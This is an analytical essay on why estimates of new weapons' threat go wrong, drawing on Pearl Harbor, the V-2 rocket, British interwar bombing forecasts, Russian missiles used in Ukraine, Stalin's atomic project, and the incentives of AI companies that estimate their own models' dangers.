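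Commanders in Hawaii also withheld information from each other. On 2 December, Kimmel learned that American intelligence had heard no radio signals from several Japanese carriers for more than two weeks. According to the *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (Dorn, 1995), Kimmel did not tell General Walter Short, the Army commander responsible for defending the base. Short was keeping his fighters on four hours' notice because he assumed he would get a warning.

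In *Pearl Harbor: Estimating Then and Now*, which the CIA declassified in 1993, Northridge blames a stereotype for leading Americans to discount evidence of Japan's military ability. Foreign observers in China had seen Japanese forces fight well and had been impressed by their aircraft. Many Americans still believed that Japan could only copy foreign weapons and that its pilots had poor eyesight. Northridge describes a military intelligence paper from about the time of the attack that forecast great fleet battles in the Pacific and perhaps raids on shipping in the Gulf of Panama. The paper did not mention Japanese ships approaching Hawaii, an example of what Schelling called a "poverty of expectations" in the foreword that SKMurphy reprints. His article is good evidence of what Americans believed, but Northridge wrote with hindsight and does not show that these beliefs caused the omission.

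Analysts can make a similar mistake without any national stereotype. In 1962, American estimators thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba, partly because doing so would break with past Soviet practice. Aerial photographs taken on 14 October proved them wrong, as the CIA's *A Crucial Estimate Relived* recounts.

### A harbour too shallow for torpedoes

In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy listed six dangers to the fleet at Pearl Harbor, with bombers first and torpedo planes second. But a torpedo dropped from a plane dives before it levels off, so in shallow water it hits the bottom. In February the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Harold Stark, wrote to Kimmel that a successful drop needed at least 75 feet of water, and preferably 150. Pearl Harbor was about 45 feet deep.

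In March, Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district, gave the depth of the water as one of his reasons for not recommending anti-torpedo baffles, a kind of protective netting. Kimmel agreed to do without them until someone developed a light and efficient net, according to *Pearl Harbor Attack*, the report of the congressional committee.

By June the US Navy had better information. In *Anti-torpedo baffles for protection against torpedo plane attacks* (1941), Admiral Royal Ingersoll told the naval districts that some British and American torpedoes now dived much less than 75 feet. He concluded that no depth of water made an anchored ship safe, though an attack was much more likely in 60 feet or more. He also noted that British planes attacking the Italian fleet at Taranto in November 1940 had dropped most of their torpedoes in 78 to 90 feet of water.

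An officer in Hawaii could take this letter to mean either that the harbour was exposed or that it was still one of the less likely targets. The Navy Court found that the letter did not change Stark's earlier view that Pearl Harbor had limited need for baffles. For almost six months before the attack, the Navy's decision therefore still rested on the old figure, although it had a correction on file.

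The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum gives the depth at Taranto as 60 to 75 feet, which would make it a closer precedent than Ingersoll thought. It also says that Japanese torpedoes normally plunged 150 feet in the open sea, so the Japanese had to modify both the torpedoes and their tactics. American officers had judged what Japan could do mainly by the performance of British and American torpedoes. This is close to Mahnken's finding that services understand foreign weapons through their own experiments.

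The Navy Court held that the best professional opinion in the United States and Britain had considered such an attack impracticable, and it classed the torpedo as a secret weapon. But this was a naval court judging naval officers, who were easier to excuse if no one could have foreseen the weapon. Ingersoll's letter suggests that professional opinion was less settled than the court implied.

Commanders could also discount warnings they had received. On 24 November, Washington told Kimmel that Japan might make "a surprise aggressive movement in any direction", and named the Philippines and Guam. Kimmel and his staff focused on the Far East because the message did not name Hawaii. They knew that Japan could launch a long-range surprise raid, but reasoned that it would not attack American territory because this would unite the American public. The same reasoning would have ruled out an attack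 on Guam, an American territory named in the message.

On the morning of the attack, two privates at a radar station in northern Oahu detected an unusually large group of aircraft about 136 miles away and telephoned the information centre. The one officer there had been on duty only once before and had received no instruction. He assumed the aircraft were American bombers due from California and did nothing.

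### The dispute over the German rocket

British intelligence did better at collecting evidence on the German V-2 rocket, and its reports reached Winston Churchill. His advisers then disagreed about whether such a rocket was possible.

Reports of long-range German weapons became frequent in late 1942, and Churchill put Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, in charge of the investigation. Aerial photographs of Peenemünde, a research station on the Baltic coast, showed two objects that looked like rockets about 40 feet long. R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, reviewed the evidence for Air Scientific Intelligence (1943). It came from secret agents, prisoners of war and photographs, and he was sure that the Germans had not planted it. He concluded that they had been developing a long-range rocket for some time and put its weight at 40 to 80 tons. He thought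 they probably had few rockets so far, and he saw bombing Peenemünde as the only immediate countermeasure.

Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, did not believe the rocket existed, because nobody had found a launcher for it. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, he argued that the rocket would need enormous thrust at take-off, which only a huge charge of solid fuel could supply. He thought a rocket that size would need a conspicuous gun or ramp to launch it.

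Cherwell's conclusion followed if the rocket used solid fuel, but the Germans were using liquid fuel, which he had dismissed. How strongly the missing launchers counted against the rocket's existence depended on his assumption about fuel. Suppose an analyst initially gives the rocket a 50% chance of existing, and photographs would reveal a large launcher 90% of the time if there were one. If the rocket certainly needs a large launcher, failing to find one lowers the chance that it exists to 9%. If there is only a 50% chance that it needs one, the same photographs lower the chance to 35%.

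The V-2 weighed twelve tons, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official American history. That was less than a third of Jones's lowest figure. Phillips (2024), in *Eighty years ago this week German secret weapons embarrass the British government*, writes that the argument in Britain centred on how heavy a warhead the rocket could carry. A heavier warhead needed a bigger rocket, so exaggerating the weapon made Cherwell's demand to see a launcher more reasonable and the rocket's existence easier to doubt.

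The dispute ended in stages. On 29 June 1943 Sandys presented the photographs at a meeting in the Cabinet War Room, where, according to Weapons and Warfare, Cherwell ridiculed the idea of a rocket base. The government could act without settling the physics, because the chance that Jones was right was enough to justify bombing one research station. British bombers attacked Peenemünde that August. In the summer of 1944 British investigators examined the wreckage of a test rocket that had crashed in Sweden and found it was much lighter than they had feared. On 8 September the first V-2 to hit London fell on Chiswick and killed three people.

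The day before, Sandys had announced that the battle of London was over, because Allied armies had overrun the launch sites of the V-1 flying bomb. But the V-2 could reach London from the German-occupied Netherlands. Sandys had himself written in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development* (Sandys, 1943) that a range of 200 miles or more, about the distance from The Hague to London, was possible if the Germans had a new fuel. He had also thought that railways would probably serve the launch sites, but German crews fired the rockets from mobile launchers, so an advancing army could not eliminate them by capturing fixed sites.

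Of the four factors in a threat estimate, Cherwell misjudged the chance that the weapon would work, and the people who expected a giant rocket misjudged the harm per use. Sandys was right that the weapon existed, but he later underestimated its use when he had most reason to celebrate.

### Who gains from alarm

None of these men stood to gain from promoting a rocket, but other people who estimate what a new weapon can do have budgets, careers or profits that depend on the answer. They often describe their own country's projects too favourably, as Herbert Lin explains in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*. A manager whose programme loses its funding can't prove that it works, so managers have little reason to be fully candid about problems. Armed services compete for money and missions, and politicians support projects that create jobs in their districts. Lin calls the deliberate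 distortion of forecasts to win approval or money "strategic misrepresentation".

One of his examples is the US Navy's rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity instead of explosives. Officials and contractors called it revolutionary, but the Navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years. The barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power. Sheila Widnall, a former Air Force secretary, suggested that a laser carried on a converted airliner might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. The laser project ended in 2011. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, pointed out that the aircraft would have had to circle inside enemy airspace.

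Lin notes that outsiders can't tell whether an optimist is lying or sincere. People often demand less evidence for good news than for bad, and a manager can do this without noticing. His examples are mostly projects that disappointed, so they do not show how often new weapons fail overall. He also describes excessive doubt about the satellite navigation system GPS. Many people were sceptical of it in the 1970s, but the US military now worries about depending on it too much.

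Optimism about a country's own weapons can raise or lower its estimate of a threat. Officers who believe in a technology have reason to fear an adversary's version of it, and the adversary's progress helps them argue for more money at home. If Mahnken is right, these officers will also notice that progress more readily than work on weapons they have rejected. But optimism can also hide a threat. In the early 1970s the United States deployed missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. American policymakers assumed that the Soviet Union would not match this for a generation. The Soviets soon did, with larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to strike first in a crisis.

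*Hyping Emerging Military Technology* (2023), by Ash Rossiter, examines the causes and consequences of such excessive expectations. They can lead to a wasted programme, and a rival that believes the claims may also start building a counter to a weapon that does not work.

Analysts and outside experts can also gain attention by raising alarm. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that worst cases have displaced evidence in American policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines, they write, while Russia is using the chemical agent chloropicrin in Ukraine. This happens easily because real incidents are rare, which leaves little to check a scenario against, and because secrecy keeps academics and industry from challenging it. Arnold and Mauroni add that the government has closed offices and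 lost specialists who could challenge such scenarios, leaving people from other fields to fill the gap. They accept that concerns about AI and biology may be valid, but want a proper threat assessment before those concerns take the place of existing threats.

Their own account complicates the idea that alarm brings larger budgets. They report that the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has been mostly flat for twenty years, despite the alarm over Iraq and Syria. In their view the same money now has to cover more possible weapons, so alarm has redirected the money without increasing it. Both have spent long careers in the field whose expertise they want the government to use more, so they too have an interest in the answer. They also want scenarios to rest on robust evidence from real incidents. Applied strictly, this would turn the bias Mahnken describes, towards weapons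 already shown in combat, into a rule.

### Who gains from delay

Officials can gain from a low estimate when preparation is expensive, because they would have to pay for it out of this year's budget and the benefit may come years later, when someone else holds their post.

Suppose preparing for an attack costs 10 units and would prevent 100 units of harm. Preparation is worthwhile if the chance of attack is above 10%. A minister who expects to leave office soon, and so counts only 30% of the harm, will prepare only if the chance is above 33%. An analyst may have the opposite incentive. If missing an attack would damage the analyst's career 20 times as much as a false alarm would, the analyst is better off warning whenever the chance is above about 5%.

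If the true chance is 15%, the analyst warns and the minister waits, even though the country would benefit from preparing. The minister can defend the delay because analysts warn at anything above 5%, so a warning alone is weak evidence that the chance exceeds 10%. Each side's incentives make the other's behaviour look more reasonable. The minister would learn more if the analyst gave a probability.

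Shortages, as well as self-interest, can delay a response to a warning. In December 1940 Bloch told Washington that he had no planes for distant searches at Pearl Harbor and that the Army was short of fighters and anti-aircraft guns. Ten months later he reported that, apart from net vessels, his local defence forces had gained only one old gunboat. Less than two weeks before the attack, Washington replied that it had no more ships or planes to spare for the time being. The Navy Court found that throughout 1941 demand for war supplies exceeded what the country could produce. The outcome alone may therefore not show whether a leader ignored a warning or believed it but had nothing to send.

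### When defences make an alarm look foolish

People accused of exaggerating a danger can fairly reply that it may have turned out smaller than they predicted because their warning led someone to act.

*Lost In Space*, an article in a Royal Air Force journal, describes alarmist intelligence about the size of the German V-weapons' warheads and the scale of the attack, which greatly worried the Home Secretary, Herbert Morrison. From August 1943, British and American aircraft dropped 120,000 tons of bombs in the campaign against the weapons. A US Department of Defense history records that Germany launched no V-1s until after the Normandy landings in June 1944 and no V-2s until September, too late to affect the outcome of the war.

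Bombing could delay the rockets and reduce their number, so an attack smaller than predicted is weak evidence that the prediction was wrong, although the rocket's technical problems also caused delays. But bombing could not change the rocket's weight, so the predictions of 40 to 80 tons were mistaken for a rocket that weighed twelve.

Other alarms can be sorted in the same way, by asking which factor the defence could have changed. If nobody can name one, the claim that the defence prevented the harm would excuse any false alarm. The claim is stronger when there is a comparison, such as between soldiers who faced gas with masks and soldiers who faced it without them.

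### What states conceal and what they reveal

Estimates also depend on what a weapon's owner lets others see. A state that reveals a capability can use it to deter rivals or to bargain, but rivals can then try to develop a countermeasure. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), a study of secret military capabilities in peacetime, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability, rather than conceal it, if it has other ways of doing the same job and rivals would struggle to respond.

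Japan's shallow-water torpedo fits the case for concealment, because its value depended on the American belief that the harbour was safe. Had the Americans known about it, they could have reconsidered their decision on torpedo nets. The case was weaker for the V-2, because nobody could stop one in flight. German propagandists spoke openly of a coming super-weapon, which made the British especially fearful, according to the modern introduction to Air Scientific Intelligence's *Miracle Weapons* (1943). Germany still hid the details of the rocket and its sites, because bombers could reach the sites.

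An intelligence service sees a biased sample of an adversary's weapons. The adversary has most reason to hide the weapons that the service could most easily counter, so a lack of evidence about them is not very reassuring. A weapon on display may be real, but the display is weak evidence that it works, because a state can also gain from being feared for a weapon that does not work yet.

Governments face a similar choice about their own intelligence. The Americans limited who could read decrypted Japanese messages because Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned they were broken. This protected the source but also kept useful messages from the commanders in Hawaii.

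### AI companies as a source of estimates

Frontier AI developers know more about their unreleased models than governments do, although some governments have begun to obtain early access. Developers have reason to exaggerate, because impressive claims attract investors, customers and staff, and also to conceal, because silence can protect a method from competitors and delay attention from regulators. A company can impress investors and still protect its method by publishing a model's test scores without explaining how it achieved them.

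A company that calls its new AI model dangerous may be giving an honest warning, but the statement also advertises how capable the model is. If the company says nothing and the model later causes harm, critics can accuse it of concealment. A company's interest in a claim does not show whether the claim is true. A warning is somewhat more credible if the company gives something up, such as revenue from a model it decides not to sell, although restricting access can also add to a product's prestige.

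Independent tests are better evidence than motives. Lin describes an experimental military algorithm for recognising missiles, trained on images of a single missile seen at an angle. When testers showed it several missiles from almost directly above, it succeeded only about 25% of the time, yet it reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. He also lists military AI systems that have worked well, including one that improves satellite detection of missile launches, and concludes that each use must be judged separately.

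Testing a model does not settle whether anyone could use its abilities to make a weapon. Judging that requires expertise that AI companies may lack. Arnold and Mauroni note that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set up an advisory council on national security in 2025, and they suggest adding specialists in biology or biological weapons to the council. They also want companies to help pay for a University of Maryland database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents involving non-state groups. The US government stopped funding the database in 2024, and the researchers still collect data but can no longer afford to maintain the database.

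## What happens to estimates when a weapon is first used

Once a weapon has been used in combat, people can base their estimates on results as well as drawings and tests. Their estimates do not always improve, because the first results are usually few and come from particular places and defences, and officials may keep applying them after conditions have changed. British forecasts of bombing in the 1930s were badly wrong even though they were based on real air raids.

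### Fifty casualties per ton

During the First World War, Germany dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain, causing 4,820 casualties (16 per ton), of whom 1,413 died. The rate was much higher in London, according to *The Expected Attack* (Titmuss, 1950), a chapter of the British official history of the Second World War. The Air Staff, which planned for the Royal Air Force (RAF), calculated 52 casualties per ton for sixteen night raids on the capital in 1917–18 and 121 for two daylight raids. In 1924 it adopted an estimate of 50 per ton for densely populated areas and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

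The night figure came from 1,088 casualties and an estimated 21 tons of bombs. In *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss lists several faults in it. Another official history put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons. More than 40% of the casualties came from just two raids. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to a shelter in the East End caused another 28. These 158 people were victims of the raids, but their number did not depend on the weight of bombs. Without them, and with the higher tonnage, the rate falls to 38 casualties per ton.

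The Air Staff also wrote in one place that 532 people were injured on 13 June 1917, in the worst raid of the war. *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015) gives the correct figure, 432, so the error probably inflated the daylight rate.

Even if the casualty rate per ton had been correct for 1918, it would not have held in a much heavier attack. As people died, went to hospital or left London, each further ton of bombs would have fallen among fewer people. But the number was easy to remember. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where it came from, and the Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute it with the Air Staff.

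The Air Staff kept raising its estimate of the weight of bombs an enemy could drop. In 1924 it expected 100 tons to fall on London in the first 24 hours and less after that. By 1937 it expected 644 tons a day. It reached this figure by assuming that Germany would have bombers able to carry 2,250 tons a day by 1939, assigning a third of them to France, and making further deductions for bad weather, British defences and other losses. It also allowed for 3,500 tons on the first day, partly because it thought Germans loved anything "Kolossal".

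In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British planning for war, assumed that an attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties per ton, this implies 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime, because coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month.

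Early reports from the Spanish Civil War made British forecasts of air-raid casualties less accurate before fuller data could correct them. In March 1938, 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, and the Air Raid Precautions Department raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton. About six months after it began using that figure, the Home Office received data on almost all the raids on the city during the war, which showed 17.2 casualties per ton. Titmuss could not establish whether all the planners saw this lower rate or how they interpreted it.

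### What the bombs did

The mass attack on London began in September 1940, a year after Britain entered the war. Titmuss's *Arithmetic of Stress* compares the forecasts with the results.

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20, in night raids |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Heaviest day's bombing of London | Up to 3,500 tons | 1,184 tons, by Germany's own claim |

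Germany dropped about 71,000 tons of bombs on the United Kingdom during the war, roughly twice the 36,000 that the sixty-day forecast implied. The forecast had assumed a far more concentrated attack, but its larger mistake was about how much harm each ton would do. The harm per ton in Barcelona, which the Home Office had been told before the war, was close to the rate in British cities.

Shelters and evacuation saved lives, so part of the gap between predicted and actual casualties reflects successful defence. The German switch to night bombing explains little of it. Daylight raids caused about 50% more casualties per ton, but the Air Staff had already based its estimate of 50 casualties per ton on night raids. Titmuss thought the gap was too wide for technical reasons alone to explain, and also blamed uncritical use of old evidence and a lack of research on high explosive.

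The Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms in April 1939, but government planners underestimated how many people the bombs would make homeless. On average, a ton of high explosive on a large city destroyed ten houses and damaged about 105 others. It made 80 people homeless for a time and another 35 permanently. By June 1941, about 2.25 million people had lost their homes, at least temporarily.

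Predictions of panic were also wrong. In 1938 a group of eminent psychiatrists suggested that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one, or, on the government's figures, 3 to 4 million cases in six months. The Spectator (1950), reviewing Titmuss's book, noted that psychiatrists found their consulting rooms deserted when the bombing came. Officials had prepared to control a mass flight from the cities, but they had to coax people into leaving.

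### What the error did to policy

Airminded's *The Shadow of the Bomber* (2005) summarises a book by the historian Uri Bialer, who found that British ministers and officials largely shared the public's fear of bombing. By the start of 1937, the Committee of Imperial Defence expected Germany to attempt a "knock-out blow" from the air in any future war. The government gave the RAF priority over the Army, and even the Army was to spend more on anti-aircraft guns than on the force it would send to the Continent. RUSI's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities*, on the defence review of 1937–38, also traces the priority for air defence to fear of a decisive German air attack.

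Bialer thought this fear helped to produce appeasement, the policy of concessions under which Britain accepted Hitler's claims on Czechoslovak territory at Munich in September 1938. Other historians give it less weight. A. J. P. Taylor argued in 1961 that the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, acted out of concern for the rights of German speakers in Czechoslovakia, not fear of air attack. Grimwood's *Aftermath of Munich* (1996) accepts that Chamberlain feared a knock-out blow but concludes that he mainly wanted to prevent a war he abhorred. Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* reports that six decades of academic debate have produced no consensus. The forecasts gave Chamberlain another reason to avoid war, but nobody can show that he would have fought in 1938 if he had expected a tenth as many deaths.

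The fear also produced useful defences. Ten days before the Munich agreement, Ismay advised in *Conclusion of Note from General Ismay to the British Cabinet* (1938) that Germany might keep its lead in striking power, but that Britain could catch up in air defence or greatly narrow the gap. Spending on air raid precautions rose from £9.5 million in 1937–38 to £51 million, according to The National Archives' *Extract from War Cabinet Minutes concerning civil defence, November 1939*. Peden points out that the RAF won the Battle of Britain in 1940 with aircraft that Chamberlain's government had ordered.

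Other preparations proved unnecessary. Time magazine reported the Home Secretary's statement that the government had distributed 38 million gas masks during the Munich crisis, but Germany never used gas against British cities. A mistaken forecast can therefore lead a government to buy the right fighters, but it is an unreliable basis for choosing them.

### How a weapon becomes ordinary

Tracy, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that gaps between a weapon's expected and actual performance usually close quickly after its first use. Beforehand, commentators may call the weapon revolutionary or dismiss it as obsolete. When its performance surprises them, they begin to describe it as one weapon among others, with real but modest effects. He calls this normalisation through use.

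Tracy's theory also covers weapons that do better than expected, whereas theories of technological hype mostly explain disappointment. He gives the example of the air-filled tyre, which spectators laughed at when it first appeared on a cycling track in the nineteenth century. It outpaced every rival, and soon all serious racers were using it, though it didn't change the nature of the sport.

Poison gas, by contrast, was feared before its use but came to seem more ordinary afterwards. At a naval conference in 1922, American, British and French representatives who knew gas from the war described it as similar to older ways of fighting. Tracy cites the political scientist Richard Price, who found that long periods without use restored the sense that gas was different. British planning fits this pattern. In 1938, twenty years after the last gas attacks on the Western Front, the Air Raid Precautions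 Department assumed that gas might make up a quarter of the German bomb load.

### Four Russian weapons in Ukraine

Tracy tests his theory on four long-range weapons that Russia first used in its war against Ukraine. He selected them by type and first use, which is better than picking weapons well known for falling short of expectations.

| Weapon | Expectation | Performance | Revised assessment |
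|---|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal, an air-launched missile | Revolutionary and impossible to stop | Ukraine reportedly stopped about a quarter of those it tried to intercept | An update of older missiles |
| Tsirkon, a cruise missile | More capable than Kinzhal | Ukraine reportedly intercepted just over a third by the end of 2024 | Useful, but not decisive |
| Oreshnik, a ballistic missile | No settled expectation | Reportedly limited damage in its first strike | Old technology in a new arrangement |
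| UMPK, a glide bomb | Primitive and a sign of desperation | Ukraine had little success stopping it | Serious, but an evolution of existing air war |

The Kinzhal is an Iskander-M ground-launched missile modified for launch from aircraft. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018 as a hypersonic weapon, meaning one that flies at more than five times the speed of sound and uses lift from the air to stay aloft and manoeuvre. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, said of such weapons, "There is no defense." Russia first fired Kinzhals in March 2022, at supply depots that ordinary missiles could also have hit. President Biden then said that the missile carried the same warhead as any other but was almost impossible to stop.

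In May 2023 a Ukrainian crew shot down a Russian Kinzhal hypersonic missile with an American-made Patriot system. The early interceptions used a type of interceptor that entered service in the late 1990s. Tracy compares the later success rate of about a quarter with the physicist Theodore Postol's analysis of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that Patriots did no better against Iraq's primitive Scud missiles. The head of the US Missile Defense Agency later told Congress that defence against hypersonic weapons was feasible.

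Russia had kept no missiles of the Oreshnik's range in service for decades, because a 1987 treaty with the United States banned them until both countries suspended it in 2019. When an Oreshnik struck Dnipro in November 2024, Ukrainian officials first took it for an intercontinental missile, a type that countries deploy only with nuclear warheads. Many reports stressed that it could carry a nuclear warhead, although the same was true of missiles Russia had been firing throughout the war. Tracy counts the Dnipro strike as the Oreshnik's only use, but Russia's defence ministry announced another, on western Ukraine, in January 2026.

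The UMPK is a cheap kit of wings and satellite guidance that lets an unguided bomb glide about 70 kilometres. Analysts paid it little attention when it appeared in early 2023. It proved hard to detect because it is small and slow and has no engine, and it let Russian aircraft attack from beyond the reach of many air defences. Commentators have since credited it with a large part in Russian advances.

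Analysts misjudged the UMPK partly because they assessed one bomb at a time and considered each one dangerous but not decisive. Russia ordered more than 70,000 kits for 2025, enough for about 190 a day. Even an accurate estimate of harm per use is of little help in judging a cheap weapon until analysts multiply it by the number of uses.

### What one use reveals

One attack gives evidence on three of the four factors in a threat estimate. It shows that the weapon can work and that its owner will use it in those circumstances, and it gives one observation of the harm per use. The fourth factor, the share of that harm that gets past defences, takes longer to estimate because it requires observing many attempts, and both sides adapt between them.

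Ukraine reported intercepting one Kinzhal on 4 May 2023 and a volley of six on 16 May. If these were its first seven attempts, and each had an independent one-in-four chance of success, the probability that all seven would succeed was about 1 in 16,000. The early engagements were therefore not typical of those that followed. The first took place over Kyiv, where Ukraine had a Patriot system, and Russia may later have changed its targets, tactics or missiles. Governments at war also have reason to exaggerate their successes. An analyst who concluded in May 2023 that Patriots could reliably stop the Kinzhal would have gone from overestimating the missile to underestimating it.

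An interception rate can go out of date quickly. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for Russian ballistic missiles had fallen from 37% in August to 6% in September. The newspaper linked the fall to changes that made Iskander-M and Kinzhal missiles manoeuvre in their final dive. One bad month may be partly chance, but a rate measured before a missile was modified is weak evidence of how often the modified version will be intercepted.

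The interception rates for Kinzhal and Tsirkon are also hard to compare, because Tracy gives the Kinzhal rate as a share of attempted interceptions and the Tsirkon rate as a share of the missiles Russia used. If Ukraine did not try to stop every Kinzhal, it stopped less than a quarter of those fired.

Interceptions alone do not explain why commentators came to see the Kinzhal as ordinary. A missile that defenders stop a quarter of the time still does three quarters as much harm as one they can never stop. The size of the warhead matters more. A Kinzhal did about as much damage as other missiles of similar size, and *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* makes the same point about Russian hypersonic weapons in general. Analysts could have worked this out before March 2022 because doing so did not require battlefield results.

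### Keeping the expectation by changing the category

After Ukraine intercepted Russia's Kinzhal missile, expectations of the Tsirkon barely fell. Many commentators decided that the Kinzhal had never been a true hypersonic weapon and that the Tsirkon would be much harder to intercept. They lowered their expectations only after Russia fired Tsirkons at Kyiv in early 2024 and Ukraine reported shooting some down.

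The distinction between the Kinzhal and other hypersonic missiles had some basis. The Kinzhal may manoeuvre less, and experts had disagreed about how to classify it. The Tsirkon has an engine that keeps pushing it after its booster burns out. But many of the people who drew the distinction had included the Kinzhal when they said that hypersonic weapons were unstoppable.

The first interception of a Kinzhal was relevant evidence about the Tsirkon if people thought the Tsirkon was unstoppable because of its speed. The Kinzhal reaches between five and ten times the speed of sound, and Russia claims nine times for the Tsirkon. The interception was weaker evidence if they were relying on the Tsirkon's ability to manoeuvre. A Ukrainian air force spokesperson gave a reason to doubt the Tsirkon in particular, saying that it slows down as it dives through the dense air near its target. Analysts who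 write down beforehand which feature matters, and which weapons share it, have less room to excuse a failed prediction.

### Stalin before and after Hiroshima

Tracy accepts that nuclear weapons do not fit the theory. People came to regard them as exceptional after their use. Stalin also had a good description of the atomic bomb but gave it little priority until the United States used it.

*Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), by the historian David Holloway, describes what Soviet spies learned about the atomic bomb. In the autumn of 1941, Soviet intelligence in London obtained the findings of the Maud Committee, British scientists who had concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible. Other spies later reported from inside the American project. By June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which the Americans first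 tested in July.

Stalin's government started a small atomic bomb project, which the physicist Igor Kurchatov led from 1943. It lacked uranium, equipment and staff, and in September 1944 Kurchatov complained about its progress to Lavrenty Beria, the head of the security police. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, President Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and Stalin showed little reaction.

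The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. On 20 August Stalin's government created a special committee under Beria to direct the atomic project, with the power to draw on the whole economy. According to a later account that Holloway cites, Stalin told Kurchatov and the munitions minister that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power, and that they must build a bomb as quickly as possible. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a large scale and not to look for cheaper methods.

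Holloway argues that Soviet leaders did not grasp the bomb's importance for international politics until August 1945. A more charitable explanation for the earlier years is that the Soviet Union was fighting for survival from 1941, and a bomb that might take many years to build could not help to defeat Germany. This explanation is weaker for the summer of 1945, when Germany had surrendered and Stalin still had not given the project the priority it received after Hiroshima. Soviet leaders may also have suspected that secret reports about such an improbable weapon were a foreign deception.

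This differs from the laboratory finding that people give too much weight to rare dangers they read about. The students in those experiments had no reason to doubt the odds on the screen, whereas a leader reading an intelligence report has to judge the source as well as the danger.

The bombing of Hiroshima showed Stalin that the weapon worked, that the United States would use it on a city, and that other governments would take notice. Soviet scientists learned little from it about the bomb's design beyond what spies had already supplied. Stalin's estimate of the threat rose sharply and stayed high, although Tracy's theory suggests it should have settled at a modest level.

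The atomic bomb may be the exception because one bomb destroyed most of a city, and nobody had a defence against it once it fell. Soldiers found defences against gas, and Russian missiles did damage similar to that of older ones. Some American leaders tried to treat the bomb as a normal weapon, and President Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use it as one would a bullet. That view did not prevail, and the long period without nuclear use since 1945 may have helped to keep the weapon exceptional. Anyone applying the theory to a new weapon should therefore first ask whether its harm per use is far outside past experience and whether defences are available. Tracy does not offer this as a rule, and one exception is too little evidence to establish it.

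### How far the theory extends

All four of Tracy's cases come from one war and involve one class of weapon. In each, the defender was Ukraine, whose allies supplied it with advanced air defences. A country without Patriots might have found the Kinzhal as hard to stop as the original warnings claimed.

His evidence about expectations comes from government reports, scholarly articles and quotations in the press. These may differ from what governments believed in private. After the Oreshnik strike, a NATO spokesperson said the missile would not deter the alliance from supporting Ukraine. NATO would have had reason to say so whatever its analysts thought. Defence budgets, requests for interceptors and declassified estimates would better show whether officials had become less worried.

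The study leaves out small drones because they carry much less explosive and do different jobs. That is a reasonable way to keep the cases comparable, but it excludes the weapon many people would name first as a revolution in this war. Tracy himself lists small drones as a recent example of an effective technology that forecasters failed to anticipate. He also cites research by Antonio Calcara and colleagues, who examined drones in several recent conflicts and found little evidence of a revolution. Their study gives his theory some support beyond missiles, though it does not trace how opinion changed after first use.

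"Normal" is also a loose standard, because a weapon can become familiar and still change how armies fight. Tracy counts the UMPK as normalised because commentators describe it as a refitted Soviet bomb, but they have also called it Russia's most effective aerial weapon against Ukrainian troops. The machine gun is now an ordinary weapon, but in the First World War it caused such heavy losses in frontal attacks that armies on the Western Front needed several years to develop tactics that worked against it.

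Early verdicts may be wrong for another reason. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* cites Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. If the law holds for hypersonic missiles, they should look most disappointing in the first few years after their debut. But it is a rule of thumb, and someone defending a failed weapon can always claim that it needs more time.

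### When the lesson comes too late

A government that waits until a weapon is used before building a defence does not pay to counter weapons that never appear. The risk of waiting depends on how long the defence takes to build and how many attacks come in the meantime.

Suppose an adversary would attack once a month, and a defence would save 100 lives in each attack but take two years to build. A government that starts work after the first attack loses 2,500 lives it could have saved, counting the first attack and the 24 that follow. If it could install the defence within a month, the avoidable loss would be about 200. An early start is worth less if the weapon may never be used. With a 20% chance of use, the expected saving from an early start on the two-year defence falls from 2,500 lives to 500, which the government can compare with other ways of spending the money.

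Ukraine's experience with the Kinzhal was close to the favourable case. Fourteen months passed between the first attack and the first interception, but the interceptor already existed and Ukraine's allies only had to supply it. Glide bombs were closer to the unfavourable case, because Ukraine still had no reliable counter more than two years after they appeared. Britain was lucky in 1939 because the bombing its planners expected at once did not come for a year, which gave the country time to build aircraft and shelters. Japan had three days to respond between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

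A single attack can also destroy so much that, even if the government learns exactly what the weapon does, it is too late to protect what was lost. Governments therefore have to estimate the effects of such a weapon mostly from tests, exercises and knowledge of the physics, rather than from the battlefield results they use for ordinary missiles.

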